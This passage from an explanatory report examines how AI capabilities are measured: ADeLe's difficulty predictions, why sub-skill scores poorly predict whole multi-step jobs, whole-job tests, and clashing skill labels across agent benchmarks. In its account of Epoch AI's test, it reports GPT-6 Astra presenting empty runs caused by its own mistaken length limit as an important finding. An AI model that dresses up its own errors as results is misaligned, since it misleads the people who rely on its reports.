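| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question, read by a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last two rows come from the first version of the study and the others from Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* version. The *Nature* supplement appears to have the captions for new tasks and new benchmarks the wrong way round in its results for the single difficulty rating, so the table follows the order in the first version, which matches the other results.

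ADeLe's labels predicted success no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones, especially new benchmarks. There, the predictor that used a summary of the words did worse than guessing, probably because it had learned which words went with success in the old benchmarks and the pattern did not hold in the new ones. The ADeLe predictor's probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

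The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to refer to the AUROC values for these two models on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87 in the first version. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so someone who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

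Predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. The AUROC for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models, which leaves the predictor with too few failures to learn from. Today's leading models are also reasoning models and are much stronger than o1, so predictions for them would probably be less accurate on new benchmarks too unless ADeLe adds harder items.

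The results support the idea that written descriptions of an item's demands capture something real about its difficulty, but they provide less support for 18 separate abilities. On new benchmarks, six labels did almost as well as all 19: knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. A single difficulty rating was only about 0.05 behind, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an average error of 9 points instead of 4.

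Zhou and colleagues reply that every label contributed something to the predictions, and that the most useful labels differ between families of models. A shorter list chosen for current benchmarks might therefore fail on future ones. They also argue that the figures understate how well the labels work. Some models have memorised answers, some answer differently each time, and the language models that mark the answers make mistakes, so no predictor could be perfect.

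The ADeLe team also checked each scale separately, using only items on which no other demand was higher. If a scale works, models should fail more often as its level rises. For 14 of the 18 scales, the correlation between demand and success was below −0.25. It was weakly negative for social sciences and humanities, everyday knowledge, and understanding other minds, and it was not negative for spatial reasoning. The team attributes this to having few demanding items on those four scales. Until ADeLe has more of them, its scores for those abilities deserve less trust than its scores for logic or mathematics.

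### Are the levels real units?

Even a scale that predicts success may not have equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same increase in temperature. A rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark may be a larger or smaller improvement in ability than a rise from 70% to 80%. If so, researchers can't use the scores to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

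ADeLe's designers tried to avoid this problem by defining levels in terms of people. In principle, an item is at level *L* if a group of 10ᴸ people has more than a 95% chance of including at least one who can solve it. If *p* is the share of people who can solve the item, the group's chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(10ᴸ)

At level 1 the group has 10 people, so *p* must be at least 26%. At level 2 it has 100, so *p* must be at least 3%. Between 3% and 26% of people should therefore be able to solve a level 2 item. But the rubric's level 2 example for quantitative reasoning is working out the price of a $50 shirt at 20% off, which surely far more than a quarter of adults can do.

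The written rubrics don't match the definition, at least in this case. The rubrics put the levels in a sensible order, so an ability of 4.3 is still higher than one of 3.3 on the same scale. But the difference between 4.3 and 3.3 may not be the same size as the difference between 3.3 and 2.3.

The scales also stop at 5+, which strong models have already reached on some abilities. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+ without changing the existing labels. They also want more "pure" items that need only a few abilities, which would help separate abilities that now tend to appear together.

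### What happens when one skill changes?

Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation. In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a test item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure and attribute this to the second ability, where the system has level 2 and the item demands 4. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the predictions can't confirm it, because the researchers observed the models without changing them. The item might be hard for some other reason that often occurs alongside a high demand on the second ability.

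To test the explanation, researchers would need to improve one ability and see what else changes. Suppose an office agent completes 30% of requests that involve similar tools and 30% of requests where the plan changes. Its developer trains it only on choosing tools, and the first rate rises to 70% while the second stays at 30%. Training a fresh copy only on following changed plans raises only the second rate. This would be strong evidence that the two skills are separate, at least in that agent. If either kind of training raised both rates, the skills might be one ability, or the training might have taught something useful for both, such as reading requests carefully.

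Few published experiments have this design. Kokel and colleagues trained their small model on seven planning abilities at once, so nobody can tell which one improved its Blocksworld plans. The much smaller gain on Logistics suggests that the training did not improve a general planning ability.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph*, trained models to use tools and tested them with T-Eval, which scores six sub-skills separately. They made their training examples from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that links people, places and things. One example asks which universities employ the Turing Award winners who work on deep learning. To answer it, a model has to make separate tool calls to find the award winners, find deep learning researchers, identify the people on both lists and look up their universities.

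After training on 2,000 such examples, the models did significantly better on T-Eval. The experiment can't show whether T-Eval's sub-skills are separate, because every example contains a full solution and so gives practice in choosing tools, filling in arguments and ordering calls all at once. A better test would give the model the right tool in every example and train it only to fill in the arguments. If the model's T-Eval scores for planning and for judging a tool's response then rose as much as its score for filling in arguments, the three would look much less like distinct skills.

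Researchers can also change what an item requires instead of changing the model. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of what could be reached in a planning problem, which improved its answers about reachability but not about landmarks. This is better evidence of a real division than a correlation would be, because the researchers removed one difficulty and only one of the two scores improved. However, the experiment covered only one model and a narrow part of planning.

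There is less evidence from inside the models. The directions that *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* found in a small model's internal activity were useful for choosing training data, but they may not be skills. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the direction for numerical calculation made the model's arithmetic worse but not its reading comprehension.

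## Do the sub-skills add up to the whole behaviour?

Even if planning and tool use are separate skills with good tests for each, an employer still needs to know how often an agent will finish a job that takes many steps and uses both. The simplest estimate is the product of the steps' success rates, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold in real jobs.

### Twenty steps in a row

If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step makes mistakes elsewhere neither more nor less likely, then

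P(whole job succeeds) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time. Small differences in a sub-skill score therefore matter a great deal, and so do small errors in measuring it. A 400-item test can measure a 95% score only to within about two points either way, and per-step rates of 93% and 97% would give completion rates of 23% and 54%.

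The formula also assumes that any mistake ruins the job. If the agent fixes half its errors, only 2.5% of steps end in an uncorrected error, and the agent finishes about 60% of jobs (0.975²⁰). In every row of the table below, the agent gets 95% of steps right on average.

| How the errors fall | Whole jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Independently, and any error is fatal | 36% |
| Independently, but the agent repairs half of them | 60% |
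| Independently, but only 5 of the 20 steps matter | 77% |
| Unevenly: 99% of steps are right in half the jobs, 91% in the other half | 48% |
| All in the same 5% of jobs | 95% |
| Exactly one in every job | 0% |

So the same per-step score is compatible with almost any result on the whole job. In practice, errors often bunch together, because an agent that misreads a request at the start will get many later steps wrong. This bunching ruins some jobs but leaves more of the others free of errors, so the agent finishes more jobs than the formula predicts. Repairing errors can matter even more. In the tool-use tests by Rezaeian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 finished 94% of its tasks when it followed an unchecked plan, although only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls.

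In OpenAI's November figures, its research agents' success rate also falls more slowly with assignment length than the formula suggests. The agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours. If an assignment twice as long were two of these in a row, they would complete about 21% of the longer ones, but they completed 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. Repairs and bunched errors could explain the difference, but researchers may also have been more selective about which long assignments they delegated.

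One hard step can make a whole task fail even when a model does other steps well. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in which nine AI models controlled a simulated robot. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and grasping objects was a problem throughout the test. The average of a robot's navigation and grasping scores would be a poor guide to whether it can do the laundry.

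### The compositionality gap

A model can also get every part right and still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the "compositionality gap" in 2022, after asking GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often got the full question wrong even when they could answer each step separately.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and a wider range of problems. In one, the model gets a book's title and must give the author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, it has to get from the title to John Boyne, and from John Boyne to 1971. Among the examples where the model gets both steps right, the gap is the share where it gets the combination wrong. The gap would be zero if getting both steps right guaranteed getting the combination right.

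Across four kinds of problem, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before it answers. The gap was also smaller for DeepSeek's reasoning model (31%) than for its ordinary one (41%). Among the Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the two largest.

Khandelwal and Pavlick made the ordinary models answer at once, without first writing down the author's name. Much of the gap may therefore come from a lack of working space, which would explain why o4-mini did so much better. But *AgentCoMa* (2025) found as large a gap for reasoning models as for others when it combined a commonsense step with a mathematical step in realistic situations. Models could usually solve both steps separately, but they solved only 51% of the combined problems, an average gap of 29%. Combining two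 different kinds of step may be harder than chaining two facts. Models have improved a good deal since that test, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a much larger failure rate. Models were given the relevant facts in the prompt and asked both a main question and its sub-questions. When they answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the main question wrong 88.9% of the time. The study concludes that the bottleneck is assembling the facts, not looking them up. However, models answered every sub-question correctly in only 21.8% of cases, so these failures make up about 19% of the whole set. In the other 78% of cases, models missed at least one sub-question.

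Another finding from the study is better evidence that combining facts is a separate skill. One model was trained with rewards for correct final answers, and another was trained to imitate reasoning written by that kind of model. They scored indistinguishably on the separate facts but 47 points apart on combining them. The study reports this as a correlation, which doesn't prove that the training method caused the difference.

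Models can also get a whole task right without doing the parts as a person would. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal activity of a small Llama model. When it had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite usually appeared in that activity before the Spanish word did. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name, even when the year was correct. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) similarly found that models can answer a two-step question correctly without answering its sub-questions correctly. The steps a person lists may therefore differ from the steps a model takes, and a low score on one of the listed steps does not necessarily mean the model will fail the task.

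Telling a model how to combine the steps does not reliably improve its answers. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) instructed four audio models to find the right part of a recording, work out the question in it, and answer that question. All four improved on factual questions, by 2 to 15 percentage points. On mathematics, two improved and two got worse, one of them by 11 points.

### Supplying the plan, the answers or the tools

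To find out where a failure occurs, researchers can do part of the work for the model and see whether it manages the rest. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 354 mathematics problems. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a roadmap of intermediate goals for each problem. The models under test then attempted the problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answer to every intermediate goal. They also attempted each goal separately. They had eight attempts at each of these tasks and passed if at least one was correct.

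The team also tried unhelpful versions of the roadmap. The table shows how many problems a small model trained by the team solved, and how many Qwen3-8B solved out of 38 from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Help supplied | Main set (354) | AIME (38) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 | 5 |
| The roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
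| The correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| The correct roadmap with wrong answers | 119 | 14 |
| The correct roadmap with correct answers | 140 | 15 |

A correct plan clearly helped, and its content mattered, since general advice and the wrong roadmap helped much less or even hurt. Correct intermediate answers let the model solve 17 more problems on the main set but no more on AIME. Even with the whole plan and every intermediate answer, the model solved only 140 of the 354 problems.

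Wang and colleagues tested six models on the main set and sorted their failures. The most common failure for every model was what they call a composition gap, in which the model reached every intermediate goal separately but failed the problem at every level of help. It covered 33% to 48% of problems, or 24% to 37% after they removed those with suspected marking or formatting errors. A roadmap alone fixed another 7% to 12%, and the intermediate answers fixed 2% to 7% more.

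These shares partly reflect how the team chose the problems. It kept only those that one small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed eight times in a row despite reaching every intermediate goal, so that model was bound to show a gap. Three models from other developers also showed a gap, so the selection doesn't fully explain it, but the percentages would be different on ordinary problems.

The word "composition" may also be too strong. Each roadmap ends with a step that turns the intermediate results into the final answer. The team neither showed this step to the models nor tested it separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that "solved every step" had therefore solved only the steps before it. Some of the composition gap could come from the difficulty of this final step, and a more detailed roadmap might trace part of the gap to an ordinary missing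 skill.

The parts came much closer to adding up when the team applied the method to programming. In a pilot with ten problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded with no help, 41.2% with a roadmap, and 88.8% with a roadmap and a set of helper functions that the team had checked. The last condition is close to giving an agent the correct tools and measuring the rest. The parts may add up better in programming because a programmer can call a working function without redoing the reasoning inside it, whereas someone solving a mathematics problem must still see how the intermediate results fit together. Ten problems are too few to be sure of this explanation.

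Other evidence also suggests that the tools can affect the result decisively. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. But on simple tool calls, the small Qwen model in *ToLeaP* made almost no formatting errors and lost most of its points on choosing the tool and working out the arguments.

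### Credit for part of the job

Milestone scores like ToolSandbox's give credit for partial progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss, but they depend heavily on the marking rule. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right will average 95% if every correct step counts, 61% if only the steps before the first mistake count, and 36% if only perfect runs count.

The robot benchmark gives partial credit, so GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71 out of 100 while completing only 61 of its 100 attempts. If each completed attempt earned full marks, the 39 unfinished ones averaged about 26. That partial credit may help in tracking whether a robot is getting better at housework, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs the dishes put away.

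The right scoring rule depends on what an unfinished or faulty job is worth. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes two professional-work benchmarks with opposite rules. OpenAI says that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, which tests assignments with several steps. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, one material error such as an invented citation makes the score zero, and OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable. The Agents' Last Exam scores are not quite comparable, because Astra's covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

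### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against rubrics listing what they would expect of a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

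Hong and colleagues stress that this does not make the work 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The chain formula would count the wrong limit as one bad step, but it spoiled every later step that relied on the data.

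A second round came out on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Fable.

The tie on the index had been a better guide a month earlier, when the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also tied at 65% on Epoch AI's work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an index score of 166 and Fable 164. The overall scores don't show the differences between subjects, as Astra led in mathematics while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. This breakdown would not obviously have predicted the later 17-point gap. In research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for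 their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. A subject score doesn't isolate these weaknesses of judgement.

The gap is also less certain than it looks. With about a dozen tasks, one or two results can move an average by several points, and staff at a single organisation set and marked all of them. GDPx, another test of complete work, ranked the two models the other way round. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built it from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes its lead over Fable 5.2 as substantial.

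### Testing the whole job or its parts

If separate scores predict complete jobs so poorly, evaluators could test complete jobs instead. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) argues that academic tests and coding challenges often fall short of everyday work. Its benchmark, GDPval, therefore requires finished products such as legal briefs and engineering blueprints. The Remote Labor Index goes further by comparing an agent's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. An employer who can run such a test on the actual job can decide whether to give it to an agent without using the chain formula or a pooling rule for combining abilities.

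Whole-job results are hard to apply to other work, though. Fable does better on Epoch AI's tasks and Astra does better on GDPx, so a company whose work resembles neither learns little about which model to choose. Whole-job results also leave the reasons for a score unclear. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% of projects at its release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The Center also gave the newer models better surrounding software, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 15.8% came from the models themselves.

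In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue for breaking down an agent's performance. They propose scoring its whole run on five criteria, including how well it keeps track of earlier information, revises its strategy and monitors its own progress. Evaluators would change one thing in the run, such as adding a fact that contradicts an earlier one or making a tool return an error, and watch how the agent responds. This measures each ability while the agent is combining it with the others to do the job. They expect agents with equal overall scores to have different profiles, and the profiles to predict different failures in use. They leave the experiment to future work, so the prediction about failures, which matters most to an employer, is still a hypothesis.

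The case for breakdowns is much stronger for explaining failures than for predicting them. Even Epoch AI's whole-job test relies on a breakdown, because staff score each requirement in the rubric separately. A rubric shows which requirements a model missed, but finding out why takes a further experiment. In the pilot study that went wrong, Epoch AI could give GPT-6 Astra the correct text limit and let it continue. If the analysis then came out well, the problem would be in how the experiment was set up. If Astra still mistook a flaw in the data for a discovery, fixing the set-up alone would not make it a dependable researcher.

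## Do different benchmarks mean the same thing by the same label?

The name an evaluator gives to an agent's failure depends on whose list of sub-skills they use. In the simulated shop that Ritchie and colleagues built, a search for Vortex Labs graphics cards came back empty because the database spells the brand as one word. Three models accepted the empty result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that it was unexpected and tried searching by product name instead. Ritchie's team says the other three models lacked adaptability, but by other teams' definitions they lacked planning, metacognition or reliability.

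In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. Psychologists still argue, for instance, about whether "grit" is much more than a new name for the older trait of conscientiousness. In AI evaluation, the jingle fallacy could lead a company to average two "planning" scores that have little to do with each other, and the jangle fallacy could lead it to pay for four differently named tests that measure the same ability.

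### What counts as planning

Teams that build tasks for AI agents have recently published several new lists of abilities. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,431 tasks from consumer apps, business and office work, and labels each task with every capability it requires from a list of ten. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from the same team at Huawei, uses the same ten capabilities to organise training data. *Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate practice tasks for agents, designed around five "capability demands".

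The table compares these lists with Ritchie's hierarchy and the taxonomies from DeepMind (Burnell and colleagues) and Fudan (Fang and colleagues).

| List | Planning | Recovering from errors |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniaBench* and *AgentOmnia* | Breaking down goals, choosing strategies, respecting dependencies and constraints, and "revising plans as new observations become available" | Under reliability and safety: "Detecting and recovering from failures" |
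| *Skill2Env* | Identifying which operations depend on others, and continually adapting the plan as the environment changes | Under error recovery: locating errors from feedback, adjusting operations and resuming the task |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Breaking a complex task into subtasks, forming intermediate goals and carrying out plans with several steps | Under adaptability: recognising that an approach has failed and changing strategy in response to feedback |
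| Burnell and colleagues | Forming "sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals" | Under metacognition: adjusting actions or strategies to correct errors |
| Fang and colleagues | An iterative process that runs from framing the problem to monitoring the outcome and "adaptive revision" | Under planning, as adaptive revision |

The teams agree that planning includes working out steps towards a goal, but they classify revising a plan after a failure differently. The Fudan team counts it as planning, Ritchie's hierarchy puts it under adaptability, and DeepMind puts it under metacognition. In OmniaBench it could count as reliability, because something failed, or as planning, because a failure such as an empty search result is also a new observation.

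The Vortex Labs search is even harder to place in Skill2Env's scheme. The software worked as designed, so there was no fault to recover from. Two of Skill2Env's task designs closely resemble this case, and both come under "environment understanding". In one, the same thing has different names in different places. The other requires an agent to check that a search was complete before concluding that something doesn't exist.

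These differences can greatly change an evaluator's conclusions. Suppose an agent fails 40 jobs. In 10 its plan was bad from the start, and in another 10 it chose a wrong tool or argument. In 12 it stuck to a sensible plan after an error had made the plan useless, and in 8 it did so after the customer had changed the request. Under Ritchie's definitions, 10 of the 40 (25%) would be planning failures. Under Skill2Env's, where adapting to a changed request is part of planning but adapting to an error is part of recovery, 18 (45%) would be. Under Fudan's, 30 (75%) would be. A developer who read only the percentage might decide that planning was a minor problem or the main one, depending on the definitions used.

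Other labels also fall under different categories in different taxonomies. Burnell's team lists working memory as an executive function because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Fang's team lists it under memory, and 633 of the 916 papers they count as directly studying memory deal with it. Under the Burnell team's scheme, those 633 papers would be at least partly about executive functions. Burnell's team also lists cognitive flexibility, which they define as switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking, as an executive function, while the Fudan taxonomy makes it part of creativity.

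### Inconsistent labels within one benchmark

A single research team can also use a label in more than one way. *OmniaBench* has ten capabilities and eight "difficulty factors", which describe why a task is hard. The factors put replanning after new observations under planning and the handling of recovery under risk and reliability, as the capability list does. But the team's analysis of errors by Claude Opus 4.7 uses a third set of categories. Planning and decomposition account for 36.7% of the errors, and another 31.0% are "meta-cognitive", mainly too little reflection and giving up too early. An agent that gives up after a failed call would therefore show poor reliability under the capability list and poor metacognition under the error analysis.

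The capability list also puts respecting constraints under planning but complying with them under reliability, and the error analysis counts constraint violations separately from planning errors. The 36.7% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent fails at "planning" as the capability list defines it.

Shen and colleagues also describe their capability scores in two ways. In the text, a model's planning score is the share of planning tasks it passed, and passing requires meeting every criterion. In the caption of the chart of scores, it is the average of the model's task scores, which give partial credit. A task on which the model earned nine-tenths of the points would count as 0 under the first description and 0.9 under the second.

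Because each task counts towards every capability on its label, a mistake in a spreadsheet can lower a model's planning score. In *AgentOmnia*, training raised a small model's pass rate on the harder part of OmniaBench, a set of 644 tasks, from 9.2% to 37.1%, and its scores rose on all ten capabilities. This doesn't show that all ten abilities improved, because a model that became much better only at using tools would pass more tasks, and most of its other nine scores would rise too.

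*Skill2Env* separates its categories more clearly, though the boundaries could be drawn elsewhere. It divides each of the five demands into 20 "difficulty patterns", and many of their descriptions exclude a neighbouring category. The pattern for replanning changes a goal or takes away a resource "without a fault", so it tests planning rather than error recovery. Saving progress before a planned break tests consistency over a long task, while resuming after an unexpected interruption tests recovery.

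### One ability with four names

The jangle fallacy is harder to spot, because nobody thinks to compare tests with different names. The following four labels may refer to much the same ability:

| Source | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | Groundedness | Staying anchored to the current context, without inventing information or losing track of the state |
| *OmniaBench* | State management | Tracking intermediate progress and keeping things consistent over long tasks |
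| *Skill2Env* | Long-horizon consistency | Tracking changes of state and keeping intermediate results consistent with them |
| Lassiter and Bent | Temporal coherence | Staying logically consistent across memory, context and intent |

The middle two labels are almost interchangeable. Groundedness is broader because it also covers making things up, which an agent can do in its first step. Temporal coherence includes consistency of intent, so an agent that kept perfect records but drifted from its goal would fail on temporal coherence and might pass on the others.

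Definitions can only suggest that two labels overlap. To test this, researchers would have to score the same models on benchmarks for all four labels and check whether those scores agree with each other more closely than with scores for a different skill, such as data analysis. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity, and a lack of agreement between tests of different things discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

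Even the word "capability" changes meaning between benchmarks. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turns questions that people posted online into 374 tasks for agents. It reports results under the heading "Capability", with columns for text files, images, video and audio, which are types of input. Qwen3-235B scored 0 on images, video and audio, but the team counted a system as failing any task whose attachments it could not accept, so these zeros may show only that the system doesn't take those files.

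Li and colleagues list the same four file types under "Tool Use" when they compare their benchmark with others, but they use "capability" to mean an ability such as reasoning when they describe how they built the tasks. Sorting capabilities by type of data is legitimate, and the 2024 interim *International Scientific Report* also did it. However, someone who put LiveAgentBench's capability scores next to OmniaBench's would be comparing file types with skills.

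### How often do benchmarks define what they measure?

Different definitions cause less trouble if each benchmark states its own clearly. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues checked how often benchmarks do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new benchmarks of language models. A keyword filter left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

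Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks, roughly 180, had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested definitions of concepts such as "harmlessness".

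The reviewers also judged that 61.2% of the benchmarks are designed to measure a composite of several abilities, such as "agentic capabilities". Bean and colleagues recommend also measuring the components separately in these cases. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, which is the most direct way to find out whether two tests with the same name give different results.

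Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks, or about 82, compared with 8.1% for alignment and 5.7% for writing code. Fang and colleagues found a similar concentration in research papers. Many tests share the label "reasoning", which is broad enough that different teams can easily interpret it differently.

Of the benchmarks, 42.6% also reuse data from existing ones, and 7.7% take their tasks only from another benchmark. Two tests with different names can therefore share some of their questions. A model that has memorised those questions will do well on both, and the agreement between its scores will look like evidence of a general ability.

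These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their answers had an average kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The review also ends in 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks that now use labels like "planning" and "adaptability". We don't know whether newer benchmarks define their terms better, but OmniaBench and Skill2Env both publish a definition for every category.

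### How a thesaurus works

Medical Subject Headings is a well-known thesaurus that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research papers. Someone who looks up "heart attack" is directed to the preferred term, "myocardial infarction", and finds papers that use either phrase. The library revises the thesaurus every year.

To build a thesaurus of AI skills, an editor would collect the terms from existing lists and group them by definition rather than name. For each group, the editor would choose a preferred term, record the others as synonyms, and write a scope note stating what the term covers and what it leaves out. The editor would then link each entry to broader, narrower and related terms. For AI evaluation, each entry would also need links to the tests that measure the skill.

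The Cognitive Atlas, a cognitive psychology resource, separates mental abilities from the tasks used to study them. Russell Poldrack and colleagues introduced it in 2011 because researchers were using terms such as "working memory" in different senses. Working memory is an ability, while the n-back test, in which people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter two places earlier, is a task. The Atlas links abilities to tasks through contrasts, which are differences between two versions of a task. The n-back test also requires eyesight and quick fingers, so a score on it doesn't isolate working memory. Comparing that score with one from a version that only requires people to spot a particular letter comes closer to isolating it.

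AI evaluators could borrow this idea. Suppose an agent completes 80% of shop requests when the database spells each brand as the customer does, and 50% of the same requests when it doesn't. The 30-point drop is a better measure of how the agent copes with a misleading result than either score, because everything else about the requests is the same.

The Cognitive Atlas is still in use. BIDS, the standard format for sharing brain scans, has a field for the Atlas's identifiers, so two laboratories that call a task by different names can show that it is the same one. It is less clear how actively the Atlas's contributors still revise the definitions.

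The closest equivalent for AI is the Intelligence Task Ontology, which Kathrin Blagec and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna published in 2022. An ontology is like a thesaurus whose relationships are defined precisely enough for a program to reason with them. This one had about 1,100 categories of AI task and nearly 2,000 performance metrics, with the benchmark results attached. Its categories are mostly kinds of work, such as answering questions or translating, so it would help someone find every translation benchmark but not every test of replanning. Its results came from Papers with Code, a public site that Meta shut down in 2025. It can no longer be updated from that source, so it remains a record of the field before AI agents became common.

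Newer projects standardise how to describe datasets and benchmarks, but not the names of skills. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files, fields and licence in a form that software can read. BenchmarkCards, a template from researchers at IBM and the University of Notre Dame, has sections for a benchmark's purpose, data and methods. An author could write "planning" in the purpose section and mean any of the definitions above. Either format could link to a shared definition of planning if one existed.

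Lassiter and Bent have built part of what a thesaurus would need, a public website called the Agent Compendium that links criteria for being an agent to the metrics and benchmarks that test them. They began it because companies and researchers disagree about what "agent" means. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A program that followed a fixed script from start to finish could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

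Their survey also shows why an entry should link to particular metrics as well as to benchmarks. Under "tool use" it includes both accuracy from MultiCAT-Bench, the share of tasks with fully correct tool calls, and the Tool Dexterity Index. The index gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for a misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that makes the best choice in seven cases out of ten has an accuracy of 70%. Its index is 0.55 if it ignored a better tool in the other three cases, and 0.4 if it misused a tool in all three.

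### A sample entry

An entry for "replanning" might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | Replanning |
| Scope note | Changing the remaining steps of a plan because new information shows that they will fail or are no longer the best choice. Includes changes after an error and changes after a new request. Excludes noticing the error, repeating the same call, and repairing damaged data. |
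| Synonyms | Plan revision; adaptive revision |
| Broader term | Planning |
| Narrower terms | Replanning after a failure (also under "error recovery"); replanning after a change of goal or circumstances |
| Related terms | Error detection; adaptability; cognitive flexibility; state management |
| Tests | PlanBench's replanning problems; *Skill2Env* tasks that use its replanning pattern |
| Partial tests | Ritchie and colleagues' adaptability examples, which also require error detection; *OmniaBench* tasks with the planning difficulty factor, which also covers long dependencies and branching plans |

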